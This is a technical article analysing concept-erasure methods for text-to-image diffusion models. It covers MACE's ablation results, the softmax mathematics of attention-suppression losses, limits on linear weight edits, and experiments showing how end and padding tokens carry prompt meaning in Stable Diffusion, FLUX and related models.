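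$$\min_{W^*_k}\;\sum_{i=1}^{q}\sum_{j=1}^{p}\big\|W^*_k e_{i,j}^{f}-(W'_k+\Delta W_{k,i})\,e_{i,j}^{f}\big\|^2+\lambda_2\sum_{j=p+1}^{p+m}\big\|W^*_k e_j^{p}-W_k e_j^{p}\big\|^2$$

The formula above indexes the embeddings $e^f$ by target $i$ because the text by Lu and colleagues pairs each target's embeddings with its own module. The published formula omits this index. Taken literally, it would fit $W^*_k$ to every module on the same prompts, which would average the modules again. Fitting $W^*_k$ is another linear regression, with a closed-form solution like that of the refinement, and the value matrices are fitted the same way.

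$W^*_k$ has the same shape as the matrix it replaces, so the finished model is no larger than the original and users have no separate module to delete. Because each target trains alone, neither the order of the targets nor competition between them affects the training. But all the targets have to fit into one linear map per layer, and Lu and colleagues report that overall performance declines as the number of targets grows from 10 to 100. They expect this decline to be an obstacle to erasing thousands.

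### What each stage adds

Lu and colleagues tested the components by erasing 100 celebrities and trying to keep 100 others. The two lists share many first names. For example, Amy Adams was to be erased, while Amy Poehler, Amy Schumer and Amy Winehouse were to be kept. They generated 25 pictures of each celebrity from five prompts, such as "a sketch of" or "an oil painting of" the person, and used a face recogniser, the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, to predict who was shown. Each group's score is the percentage of pictures in which the top prediction is the person named in the prompt. It should be low for erased celebrities and high for retained ones. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the retained score and 100 minus the erased score, so it is low if either part is low.

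| Configuration | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.48 | 93.88 | 6.79 |
| Refinement only | 67.79 | 85.05 | 46.72 |
| Refinement, LoRA, weighted-sum fusion, uniform timesteps | 0.08 | 32.16 | 48.66 |
| Refinement, LoRA, closed-form fusion, uniform timesteps | 18.70 | 61.78 | 70.21 |
| Full method (as above, with timesteps mostly from 200 to 400) | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

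Refinement alone lowers recognition of the erased celebrities by almost 29 points, although its objective contains no term for their names. This fits the view that residual information contributes to a likeness, though the small shift in the names' own keys may also contribute. Two thirds of the pictures still show the named celebrity. This result also depends on how strongly the edit protects other text. Lu and colleagues write that this variant can't balance erasure with protection, and that it erases less well when protection has priority.

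Combining the LoRA modules with weighted-sum fusion makes the erased celebrities almost unrecognisable, but two thirds of the pictures of retained celebrities fail as well. This is probably because all the modules were trained on pictures of people with the same loss. Averaging shrinks what is specific to one celebrity, such as Bill Clinton, to a hundredth, but it preserves what the modules have in common, which would weaken the response to any person's name.

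Replacing the weighted sum with closed-form fusion nearly doubles the retained score, from 32.16% to 61.78%, but the model also generates some of the erased celebrities again. Lu and colleagues credit the higher score to less interference between modules. But closed-form fusion also adds a term that protects chosen text, and the protected names are those of the same 100 people whose pictures make up the retained score, so the two effects can't be separated using the table. Because the retained scores cover only protected celebrities, the model may do worse at generating people who were neither erased nor protected.

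Restricting the timesteps improves both scores, by 14 points for erased celebrities and 23 for retained ones. The gain on the retained side is what the argument about shared names predicts. The gain on the erased side probably comes from concentrating a short run, since about 43 of the 50 steps now fall between 200 and 400 instead of about 10. (The full method's overall score was the highest in 2024, but *Semantic Surgery* (2025) has since reached about 96.5% on the same task.)

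A model can also get a low score for erased celebrities by producing pictures without faces. *TEA* (2026), which uses a celebrity benchmark of the same design, points out that a picture with no detectable face counts as not recognised. Lu and colleagues measure the share of pictures with faces when they compare MACE with other methods, but not for the variants in the ablation. The 0.08% score might therefore reflect strangers' faces, ruined pictures or a mixture of both.

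Every edited model in the table includes the refinement, so the table shows what suppression adds to the refinement but not what it would do alone. Adding LoRA training and fusion to the refinement lowers recognition from 67.79% to 4.31%. The table has no row for LoRA training on the unrefined model, so it is unclear whether suppression needs the refinement to clear the surrounding words first or would hide the names nearly as well without it. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses the masked loss and the fusion without describing a refinement stage, so its ablation is the nearest substitute for the missing row. The simplest variant in that ablation left 4.36% of erased targets and 60.50% of retained ones recognisable, on a different mix of celebrities and objects.

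### Training only the keys or only the values

The second ablation keeps the task and changes which matrices the LoRA modules adjust.

| Matrices trained | Update steps | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 50 | 12.72 | 80.54 | 83.77 |
| Values only | 50 | 0.77 | 38.65 | 55.63 |
| Values only | 25 | 3.28 | 62.74 | 76.11 |
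| Values only | 10 | 10.47 | 77.81 | 83.26 |
| Values only | 5 | 12.72 | 80.45 | 83.73 |
| Values only | 3 | 14.46 | 81.70 | 83.58 |
| Values only | 1 | 15.39 | 82.37 | 83.48 |
| Keys and values | 50 | 4.31 | 84.56 | 89.78 |

The loss measures attention, which within a layer depends only on queries and keys. Training the values can still lower the loss because they affect the layer's output, which becomes part of the image features from which later layers compute their queries. Training the values alone therefore lowers the loss only by changing the image features until they no longer match the concept's keys, which also interferes with the picture itself. This probably explains why 50 steps of value training reduce the retained score to 38.65%, a result that Lu and colleagues call intriguing but do not explain.

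When training can also change the keys, it can reduce the loss directly. As attention falls, the loss should then push the values to change less, which would explain why training both has much milder side effects. The best variant still changes the values as well as the keys, so MACE's second stage both lowers the weight of the concept tokens and alters what they contribute. Its results therefore can't be credited purely to lower attention.

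The row for a single step is hard to reconcile with the first ablation. A LoRA addition normally starts at zero, and one update at the learning rate used for celebrities, 0.0001, should barely change it. Yet recognition of the erased celebrities is 15.39% after that step, compared with 67.79% for refinement alone. Lu and colleagues grant that value training might seem efficient, since small adjustments give satisfactory results, but note that its best score is well below that of training both matrices. They don't comment on the gap between the two tables. Fusion is an unlikely cause, because when the additions are near zero, it is fitted only to the refined keys and values on the targets' prompts.

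Alternatively, the refinement-only row may have used stronger protection for other text than the other experiments did, which would fit the remark about giving protection priority. In that case, refinement at the full method's settings might already reduce recognition to about 15%, and the suppression loss would account for roughly the last 11 points instead of 63. A run with zero LoRA steps and otherwise identical settings would show which explanation is right, but neither table includes one.

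## What the mathematics of softmax implies

Forget-Me-Not and MACE both train on the output of a softmax, so some of what this training can achieve can be worked out from the softmax formula without generating images. Both papers state their losses but don't work out the gradients, so the derivations here are not from those papers. The derivations use only the attention formula and ordinary calculus, and unless noted, they apply to one image position in one layer at one timestep.

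### Where the removed weight goes

The weights at an image position sum to one, so any weight that the concept token loses has to go to other tokens. Let $s_j$ be the logit of token $j$, meaning the scaled dot product of query and key before the softmax, and let $a_j$ be the resulting weight:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose training lowers the concept token's logit $s_c$ until $a_c$ is practically zero and leaves the other logits alone. Every other weight then grows by the same factor, $1/(1-a_c)$. The weights in this example are illustrative, not measured:

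| Token | Weight before | Weight after | Share outside the start token, before | Share outside the start token, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.92 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Other words | 0.01 | 0.010 | 12.5% | 20% |
| "puppy" | 0.03 | 0 | 37.5% | 0% |
| End and padding tokens | 0.04 | 0.041 | 50% | 80% |

About 95 per cent of the freed weight goes to the start token, which already had most of the attention, as it did in the measurements of Yi and colleagues. The end and padding tokens gain almost nothing in absolute terms. But the start token carries no information about the prompt, so whatever depends on the prompt has to come from the other tokens. Perfect suppression would cut the total weight on those other tokens from 0.08 to about 0.05 and raise the end and padding tokens' share of it from 50 to 80 per cent. The loss doesn't cover the end and padding tokens, and in a prompt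 about a puppy, they can contain residual information about the puppy. How much of the picture they determine also depends on their value vectors.

When Zhang and colleagues set the scores for "Elon Musk" to zero during generation, they skipped this redistribution, so the remaining weights summed to less than one. Training and zeroing give nearly the same result when the weights are as small as those in the table. But if the concept token had a weight of 0.4 at some position, training would raise the other weights there by two thirds, while zeroing would leave them unchanged.

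A loss can also specify where the freed weight should go. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) does this for language models. Its method scales down the attention on tokens that carry the facts to be forgotten, divides all the weights by their new total so that they sum to one again, and trains the model towards the resulting weights. Forget-Me-Not and MACE specify only the concept tokens' weights, and the gradient determines the other tokens' weights.

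### How hard the loss pushes

For a single concept token, the loss at one position is $a_c^2$. The derivative of $a_c$ is $a_c(1-a_c)$ with respect to its own logit and $-a_c a_j$ with respect to the logit of any other token $j$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial a_c^2}{\partial s_c}=2a_c^2(1-a_c),\qquad \frac{\partial a_c^2}{\partial s_j}=-2a_c^2a_j \quad (j\neq c)$$

Gradient descent moves against these derivatives, so it lowers the concept token's logit and raises each of the others in proportion to the attention that token already has. With the weights in the table, the start token gets 0.92/0.97, or about 95 per cent, of the total increase. Training therefore strengthens the start token directly, in addition to the attention it gains when the concept's weight falls.

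The push on the concept's logit fades quickly as its weight falls. The plain norm, which the public code for Forget-Me-Not uses, fades more slowly. For a single score, the norm is $a_c$ itself and the push is $a_c(1-a_c)$:

| Weight of the concept token | Push with the squared loss | Push with the plain norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.21 |
| 0.03 | 0.0017 | 0.029 |
| 0.003 | 0.000018 | 0.0030 |

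When an attention score falls from 0.03 to 0.003, the gradient on its logit shrinks by a factor of about 97 with the squared loss and about 10 with the norm. The norm has a constant slope in the score, but a score near zero barely changes when its logit changes, so the gradient still shrinks. When the loss includes many scores, the norm's gradient is the squared loss's gradient divided by a single number, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. Adam, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, which would cancel much of the difference between the two losses and some of the shrinkage.

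The concept token's attention weight can't reach zero, since softmax gives every token with a finite logit a positive weight. Each hundredfold reduction requires the token's logit to fall by about another 4.6 relative to the other tokens' logits.

With several concept tokens, the squared loss can raise the attention to one of them for a while. If $S$ is the sum of their squared weights at a position, the derivative with respect to the logit of concept token $k$ is $2a_k(a_k-S)$, which is negative when $a_k$ is smaller than $S$. If "Musk" has a weight of 0.3 and "Elon" 0.01, $S$ is about 0.09, and the next step raises the logit of "Elon". The effect is small and corrects itself once the weights are closer together.

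### What happens to the values

A layer's value matrix affects the loss only through the attention maps of later layers, which is why value-only training in MACE disturbs the image features. The last of the 16 cross-attention layers has no later map to affect, so its value matrix gets no gradient. In MACE, the LoRA addition to this matrix should stay at zero if it starts there, leaving only the two algebraic stages to change that layer's values.

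The attention loss doesn't directly require the model to lose the concept's visual content. The value of "puppy" could still contain everything it contributed before training, and the loss would be close to zero as long as its attention weight was tiny. The convolutions and self-attention layers could also keep whatever they store about how puppies look. Training may damage some of this content, but the damage doesn't lower the loss.

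Other unlearning methods can erase a concept while leaving its attention map active. *SPARE* (2026) describes fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to draw a garbage truck when the prompt says "gas pump". As training progresses, the attention of the "gas pump" token increasingly concentrates on the truck's pixels. *SIEVE* (2026) suppresses attention values to make vision-language models forget, yet the attention patterns in the last two layers remain very similar to the original model's. The brightness of a map is therefore not good evidence about removal, since a model can also keep its visual knowledge of a concept whose map is dark.

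### One key matrix for every token

Training can't adjust the logit of "puppy" by itself, because each layer uses the same key matrix $W_k$ for every token in every prompt. If $e_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $q$ is the query, the logit is $s_j=q^{\top}W_ke_j/\sqrt d$. Combining this with the derivatives above gives the gradient for the matrix:

$$\frac{\partial a_c^2}{\partial W_k}=\frac{2a_c^2(1-a_c)}{\sqrt d}\;q\,(e_c-\bar e)^{\top},\qquad \bar e=\frac{1}{1-a_c}\sum_{j\neq c}a_je_j$$

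Here $\bar e$ is the average embedding of the other tokens, weighted by attention, so it lies close to the start token's embedding. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the logit of any other embedding $e'$, at an image position with query $q'$, by

$$\Delta s'=-\eta\,\frac{2a_c^2(1-a_c)}{d}\,(q\cdot q')\,\big((e_c-\bar e)\cdot e'\big)$$

A word's logit falls at puppy-like image features if its embedding has a positive dot product with $e_c-\bar e$, which is likely for words close in meaning to "puppy". This is useful for "pup", since a good erasure should cover synonyms, but it may be unwelcome for "corgi" or "kitten". The loss cannot distinguish synonyms from related concepts that should survive, so the same term that extends the erasure to synonyms also damages related concepts. After erasing Elon Musk and Taylor Swift together, Zhang and colleagues saw slight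 changes of pose and style in pictures of "man" and of Bill Gates, and they suspect that the method affects close concepts more than distant ones. The formula predicts this, but a few sample pictures are weak confirmation.

The formula may also help explain why a rank-1 LoRA is enough for MACE. Since the start token dominates $\bar e$ nearly everywhere, the vector $e_c-\bar e$ is almost the same at every position for a given prompt. The sum of the gradients over positions is therefore close to rank one within each attention head.

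The shared matrix also means that a different embedding could bring the concept back. That embedding would need a key that still matches puppy-like features under the edited $W_k$ and a value close to the one "puppy" used to supply. This is plausible in a single layer, because a rank-1 change affects keys only to the extent that embeddings align with one direction. It is less certain across 16 layers, because one embedding has 768 numbers, too few to guarantee the right key and value in every layer at once.

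An exact match may not be necessary, though. The contributions of different tokens add up, and a prompt has 75 positions between the start token and the final end token. Thirty tokens with puppy-like values and a weight of 0.001 each would together contribute as much as one such token with a weight of 0.03. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, but only a search on the edited model, for example by textual inversion, can show whether suitable embeddings exist.

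### Ignoring the whole prompt

A model that puts all its attention on the start token, whatever the prompt, also minimises the attention loss. The start token has the same embedding in every prompt, including the empty one, so at each sampling step this model would make the same prediction with the prompt as without it, and the guidance factor $w$ would have no effect.

The gradient pushes training towards this outcome. About 95 per cent of the upward push in the example goes to the start token's logit, and a change to $W_k$ that raises this logit for one prompt raises it for all prompts at similar image features. Words unrelated to puppies then lose attention weight too. A short training run may end long before this matters, but the attention loss does not penalise it.

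Several kinds of extra loss term would discourage a model from ignoring captions. One is an ordinary denoising loss on varied captioned pictures, since a model that ignored the captions would predict the noise less accurately. Forget-Me-Not has a visual denoising loss, but it covers only prompts that name the target.

A preservation term, which keeps keys and values for other text close to the originals, would also penalise a matrix that drew all attention to the start token, because that matrix would give the protected text the wrong keys. MACE has such a term in its fusion stage but not in the suppression stage before it.

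A loss with a complete target, like the one in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, would also work for the prompts it covers, because it penalises a model that takes weight from the wrong words.

Holding the start token fixed is a more specific safeguard. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which solves for new weights algebraically, requires every edit to leave the start token's projection unchanged. With an attention loss, this would block the most direct route to the degenerate solution, but not every route. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering the logits of all the words by five has the same effect as raising the start token's by five.

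### Whether a linear edit can spare everything else

A preservation term protects the text included in it. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate* that editing the key and value matrices may not preserve a wide range of other concepts, however carefully one chooses the edit. Their argument applies to any method that adds a fixed matrix $\Delta W$ to these matrices, including MACE.

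They begin with an upper bound on how far a layer's output can move. If $E$ is the matrix of a prompt's token embeddings and $h$ runs over the attention heads, then

$$\|\text{change in output}\|\;\le\;\sum_h\Big(C_1^h\,\|\Delta W_k^hE\|_F+C_2^h\,\|\Delta W_v^hE\|_F\Big)$$

The constants depend on the original weights and on limits on the size of the embeddings and image features. Lee and colleagues conclude that $\Delta WE$ should be small for everything except the target, where it must be large enough to change the output and erase the target.

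To find out how small it can be, they assume that the token embeddings of the other concepts come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. Component $r$ has probability $\pi_r$, mean $\mu_r$ and the same variance $\sigma_r^2$ in every direction. On average, the change for these concepts is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta WE\|_F^2=C_3\,\|\Delta W\|_F^2+\sum_r\pi_r\,\|\Delta W\mu_r\|_F^2$$

where $C_3$ is an average of the variances. (The proof in their appendix multiplies it by the number of tokens, which the main text omits. The appendix is right, and the argument is the same either way.) A careful choice of $\Delta W$ can make the second term zero but not the first, which grows with the size of the edit. A stronger erasure therefore raises the bound for every other concept.

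The derivation of the first bound contains two errors, both of which make $C_1$ too small. Lee and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant for the softmax, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input, of $\sqrt{m-1}/m$ for $m$ tokens, or about 0.11 for 77 tokens. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the correct constant is one half, more than four times as large. The sensitivity is lower where one token dominates. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) cites a local bound of $2x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the largest weight, which is about 0.15 when the start token has a weight of 0.92. The proof also measures the image features by their largest entry where it needs their Euclidean length. Correcting both errors makes the bound looser but doesn't change its form.

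A more serious limitation is that an upper bound can rise without the output changing. For example, if an edit adds the same vector to every token's key, $\Delta W_kE$ may be large, but all the logits at a position shift equally and the attention weights stay the same. Lee and colleagues therefore say only that the other concepts may not survive.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption of equal variance in every direction. With a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for a token's embedding, the first term becomes $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta W\Sigma\Delta W^{\top})$, which is small if the edit acts in directions where the other concepts hardly vary. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman et al. (2026) use this property by computing the covariance of the concepts to be kept and choosing an erasure direction that gives little weight to the components those concepts depend on.

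SPEED takes the idea to its limit by confining edits to the null space of the retained concepts, the set of directions in which their embeddings have no component. For a chosen list, $\Delta W E$ is then exactly zero, so a linear edit does the listed concepts no harm. But the null space has $768-r$ dimensions, where $r$ is the number of independent directions that the retained embeddings span, so it shrinks as the list grows. With a long and varied list, the edit has to use directions that are only approximately null, and the retained concepts begin to degrade. SPEED therefore drops from the list the concepts that the erasure would affect least. Lee and colleagues' argument is weak for a short list of protected concepts and becomes stronger as the list approaches everything else the model can draw.

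Their own remedy is a nonlinear gate, which multiplies the edit by a factor that depends on the whole prompt. Ideally the factor is one for the target concept and zero for everything else. They concede that a perfect gate is infeasible and train an approximate one. Because the gate's output varies with the prompt, the gate can't be merged into a fixed weight matrix as a LoRA can, so people who download the model could presumably remove it.

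Lee and colleagues also tested the gate's contribution by erasing 50 celebrities with and without it, keeping the rest of the training the same. With the gate, 0.37 per cent of the erased celebrities' pictures were still recognisable, compared with 9.83 per cent without it, when the edit is linear. For 100 other celebrities, recognition was 88.26 per cent with the gate and 83.96 per cent without it. The linear edit did more damage to artists' styles. Their CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, was 29.01 with the gate, about the same as in the original model, and 25.64 without it.

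The damage can be much worse if the right text is not protected. When MACE erased the styles of 100 artists, the CLIP score for 100 other artists barely changed, but recognition of celebrities fell from 90.86 to 10.79 per cent. This fits the argument about diverse concepts, although celebrities may be closer to the target than they seem, since the prompts for both groups contain people's names.

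## Experiments that swap or blank tokens

An attention suppression loss acts on the tokens that name the target concept, so its success depends on how much of the concept the text encoder has put into the other tokens. Researchers can measure this on an unmodified model by overwriting some of the encoded prompt's embeddings with other embeddings, zeros or noise, and checking whether the concept still appears.

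Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, which pad every prompt with copies of the end token, so a prompt of five one-token words has 71 end tokens, each with its own embedding. For these two models, "end tokens" below means the first one and all its copies.

Lu and colleagues encoded a prompt about a puppy, replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the final end token, and still got a picture of a puppy. The other embeddings still held enough information about the puppy to produce one. They show this in sample pictures but don't report how often it happened.

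They use the result to justify rewriting the words around the concept, such as "on the grass". But their swap leaves all the end tokens in place and adds one more, so the puppy could have come entirely from the end tokens. To show that "on the grass" carries enough information about the puppy to matter, they would have had to blank the end tokens too.

### Swapping and blanking the end tokens

Yi and colleagues ran the largest swap experiment, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made 3,000 pairs of prompts, 2,000 from a template ("a blue bird", "a brown chair") and 1,000 from longer natural sentences. They then swapped the end tokens within each pair, so the model received, for example, the words "a blue bird" followed by the end tokens of "a brown chair".

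They compared each picture with both prompts. Besides the CLIP score, they used BLIP-VQA, which puts questions such as "a blue bird?" to a model that answers questions about pictures and records the probability of "yes". They also repeated the swap with only the keys or only the values of the end tokens:

| Part of the end tokens swapped | CLIP score, prompt that gave the words | CLIP score, prompt that gave the end tokens | BLIP-VQA, prompt that gave the words | BLIP-VQA, prompt that gave the end tokens |
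|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values | 0.2363 | 0.2758 | 0.3325 | 0.4441 |
| Values only | 0.2538 | 0.2628 | 0.3724 | 0.3984 |
| Keys only | 0.3132 | 0.1875 | 0.7127 | 0.2379 |

After the full swap, the pictures match the end tokens better than the words. This is also true on a third measure, in which a vision-language model describes the picture and rates the match (0.7213 for the end tokens, 0.6473 for the words). The words still have some influence, since pictures from unedited prompts have a CLIP score of 0.3110 and a BLIP-VQA score of 0.8999, well above the swapped pictures' scores for either the end tokens or the words. In the examples, the object usually comes from the end tokens, but a colour or texture named in the words often remains.

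The last row matters for methods that work on attention. Swapping the keys alone hardly affects the picture, so the end tokens' influence comes mainly through their values. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the start token's dominance, which leaves the other keys only small weights to redistribute. Attention to the end tokens can still matter, since swapping only replaces one end token's key with another's, whereas a suppression loss would push the weight towards zero. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting the end token's attention map to zero dramatically changed the content of the picture.

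Yi and colleagues also plotted the attention maps of the mixed prompts, and the maps of the words took the shape of whatever object the end tokens had produced. In one case, the map of "chair" outlined an object that was not a chair. A token can therefore have a bright map over an object that it did not produce. This weakens the premise behind attention suppression, because the map of "puppy" may partly result from a puppy that the end tokens have already produced. It also weakens a second piece of evidence from Lu and colleagues, who take the attention maps of the surrounding words as a sign that these words contain the concept.

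In a separate test, Yi and colleagues overwrote either all the words or all the end tokens with zeros or random noise:

| Words | End tokens | CLIP score with the prompt | BLIP-VQA | Similarity to the unedited picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.3110 | 0.8999 | 1.0000 |
| Zeros | Kept | 0.2999 | 0.7467 | 0.8887 |
| Noise | Kept | 0.3008 | 0.7669 | 0.8791 |
| Kept | Zeros | 0.2407 | 0.5392 | 0.6732 |
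| Kept | Noise | 0.2153 | 0.3606 | 0.6038 |

With no text guidance, the same model had a CLIP score of about 0.17 on a different set of captions. Relative to that rough baseline, zeroing every word removes less than a tenth of what the prompt adds to the score, while zeroing every end token removes about half. The loss from removing the words is larger on BLIP-VQA, which measures details. The two groups of tokens overlap in content, so suppressing only one group leaves much of the prompt's meaning available in the other.

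The start token seems to carry no information about the prompt. When Yi and colleagues filled all 77 positions with it, the pictures were unrelated to the prompt. When they kept one start token and filled the other 76 positions with end tokens, the pictures matched the prompt again.

They suggest two reasons why the end tokens have so much influence: each one can draw on the whole prompt, and there are usually many of them. To test whether the number matters, they repeated the words of a prompt ("a yellow cat a yellow cat"), which left less room for end tokens. The pictures then matched the words more closely, but this could be because there were more words or because there were fewer end tokens. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *STEDiff* that a single end token can be enough to produce a picture with much the same content as the full prompt. They also found that later end tokens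 drift away from the first, especially in complex prompts.

### Removing an object from the end tokens

Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind *Erased but Recoverable*, studied a practical version of the problem in *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*. Stable Diffusion 1.4 tends to draw glasses when the prompt is "a man without glasses". Over 1,000 such pictures, an object detector's average confidence that glasses were present was 0.819.

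They blanked embeddings to find out where the glasses came from. In their sample pictures, the glasses remained when they zeroed either the embedding of "glasses" or all the end tokens. Zeroing both removed the glasses, and the detector's average confidence fell to 0.084. So either source was enough by itself to produce the glasses, which fits the overlap that Yi and colleagues found.

They also set the attention map of "glasses" to zero and left everything else unchanged. An attention suppression loss aims for this same result, yet the glasses still appeared in the image. As in Forget-Me-Not's "Elon Musk" example, the evidence is an illustration rather than a measurement.

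Blanking works less well on longer prompts. When Li and colleagues added 8, 16 or 32 descriptive words after "glasses" and again zeroed both the word and the end tokens, the detector's confidence was 0.393, 0.455 and 0.427. They attribute this to information about the glasses in the added words. CLIP's causal mask allows this because the added words come after "glasses". However, the table doesn't give the confidence for the long prompts before blanking, so it is unclear how much blanking lowered it. They add that blanking still works on some long prompts when most of the words name visible objects.

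The end tokens are also highly redundant. Li and colleagues compressed the tokens' embeddings into fewer independent directions and found that, on average over 100 pictures, about eight directions were enough to reproduce the original picture almost exactly. This suggests removing the unwanted object from all the end tokens together, which their method does in two steps.

#### Soft-weighted regularization

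The first step stacks the embedding of the unwanted word and those of all the end tokens into a matrix $\chi$. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into independent components, each with a singular value $\sigma$ that measures its size. The method shrinks each value and rebuilds the matrix:

$$\chi=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad \hat\sigma=e^{-\sigma}\sigma$$

A component with $\sigma=0.1$ keeps about 90 per cent of its size, one with $\sigma=1$ keeps 37 per cent, and one with $\sigma=10$ shrinks almost to zero. Li and colleagues assume that the largest components represent the unwanted object. As evidence, they show that deleting the top two components removes glasses or a beard, while deleting the bottom 70 leaves them in place.

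However, nothing in the decomposition singles out the glasses. The matrix contains one embedding for "glasses" and about 70 similar summaries of the whole prompt, so its largest components should represent whatever the summaries have in common, including the man. The man probably remains in the picture because the embedding of "man" is not in the matrix, so it doesn't change. If so, this step is a gentler form of blanking the end tokens. In the paper's own tests, multiplying the matrix by a fixed factor of 0.1 changed parts of the picture that should have stayed, because the end tokens describe the wanted content too.

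#### Optimising the embeddings during generation

The second step adjusts the cleaned embeddings while the model is drawing. Let $A^{+}$ be the original attention maps of the words to keep and $A^{-}$ those of the unwanted word, and let a hat mark the maps that the adjusted embeddings give. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\big\|\hat A^{+}-A^{+}\big\|^2-0.5\,\big\|\hat A^{-}-A^{-}\big\|^2$$

The first term keeps the maps of the wanted words close to the originals. The second is meant to weaken the map of the unwanted word, but it rewards any change from the original map, including a stronger one. The method makes 10 updates at each of the first 20 sampling steps, which adds about half a minute per picture. Unlike Forget-Me-Not and MACE, it changes the prompt's embeddings, not the model's weights.

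On 100 everyday captions, each with a randomly chosen object to remove, the detector's confidence started at 0.4509. Cleaning the end tokens reduced it to 0.3668, adding the preservation term to 0.3331, and adding the suppression term to 0.1321. Most of the reduction came when the suppression term was added. This seems to conflict with the finding that zeroing the attention map fails to remove the object, but the optimisation can change every embedding in the prompt, including the end tokens. It may remove the object by changing what those tokens contribute, with the darker map as a side effect. Running the optimisation without first cleaning the end tokens would help to settle this, but the ablation doesn't include that test.

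Removing the preservation term strengthened suppression, lowering the detector's confidence further, to 0.0692, but it also changed the pictures more. Their structural similarity to the originals, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.407 without the term and 0.552 with it.

Several later methods also act on the whole prompt. *Semantic Surgery* subtracts the concept from the entire text embedding before generation, on the grounds that the model can rebuild a concept from traces in unrelated tokens. *CE-SDWV* (2025) removes the concept's main components from every text token. *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space* (2024) modifies the values at every position except the start token, which fits the finding that the end tokens act mainly through their values.

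### Padding in other models

*Padding Tone* uses two kinds of intervention to test whether the same is true of six other text-to-image models, which don't include Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5.

The first, Intervention in the Text Encoder, uses a neutral filler called clean pads, which are the embeddings of a prompt that consists only of padding. The researchers build two mixed prompts. One keeps the embeddings of the real prompt tokens and replaces the padding with clean pads. The other replaces the prompt tokens with clean pads and keeps the padding that was encoded together with the prompt. If the second mixture still produces a picture that fits the prompt, the encoder must have put meaning into the padding. Clean pads are a better filler than zeros or noise because the denoiser was trained on embeddings like them.

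They wrote 500 prompts, generated 10 pictures from each for every condition, and compared the results with pictures from the full prompt. Their distance measure, KID, is lower when two sets of pictures have more similar features:

| Model | Text encoder during image training | KID, only prompt tokens kept | KID, only padding kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
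| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the three models with frozen encoders, replacing the padding changes almost nothing, and the padding alone produces pictures unlike the originals. *Padding Tone* reports that Stable Diffusion XL, which also has frozen encoders but is not in this comparison, does not use the padding either.

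The other two models store meaning in the padding. LDM is an early latent diffusion model whose text encoder was trained together with the image model. LLaMA-UNet connects the language model LLaMA to a U-Net and adapts LLaMA with LoRA. LLaMA-UNet's padding produces images closer to the originals than its prompt tokens do. Most of this meaning is in the padding nearest the prompt. The first fifth of the padding gives a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. When the researchers scaled down the LoRA, the model used fewer padding tokens, so training had caused the encoder to spread information into them.

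Replacing every token except the end token gave a CLIP score of 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt, and 0.30 in Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 0.34. One token out of 77 is therefore enough to produce a picture that fits most of the prompt. This is because CLIP is trained to match pictures against the embedding at the end token, so that embedding has to summarise the text.

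The second intervention, Intervention in the Diffusion Process, is for models with joint attention, where the text embeddings change during denoising, so padding that carries no information when it leaves the encoder could gain some later. The researchers run the model on the real prompt and on a prompt of pure padding at the same time. Before every attention block, at every step, they overwrite the tokens they want to blank with the matching tokens from the pure-padding run. Information can then reach the image only through the tokens they didn't overwrite.

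In FLUX, the padding tokens do pick up information from the prompt. With only the padding active, the CLIP score with the prompt is 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for pure padding. The similarity to the full-prompt picture is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for pure padding. With only the prompt tokens active, the CLIP score stays at 0.33, but the similarity to the full-prompt picture is 0.91, so some visual detail is lost. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", the padding alone gave a cosy-looking picture that didn't match the rest of the description well. *Padding Tone* reports the same use of padding in Stable Diffusion 3 but gives figures only for FLUX.

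### Which token fills the prompt

These results seem to contradict the ones from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, where the end tokens, nearly all of which are padding, influence the image most. In Stable Diffusion 2, the padding is almost useless. Much of the conflict probably arises because the versions pad with different tokens.

Stable Diffusion 2 replaced the original CLIP text encoder with one from OpenCLIP, according to AssemblyAI. In *Correrct Transformers Pad Token*, patrickvonplaten ran an OpenCLIP tokenizer on the word "hello" and got a start token, the word, one end token and 74 zeros. Zero is the number of the exclamation mark in CLIP's vocabulary, so Stable Diffusion 2 presumably pads with exclamation marks. The padding also depends on the software, since the same discussion concerns a widely used version of the tokenizer that padded with the end token by mistake.

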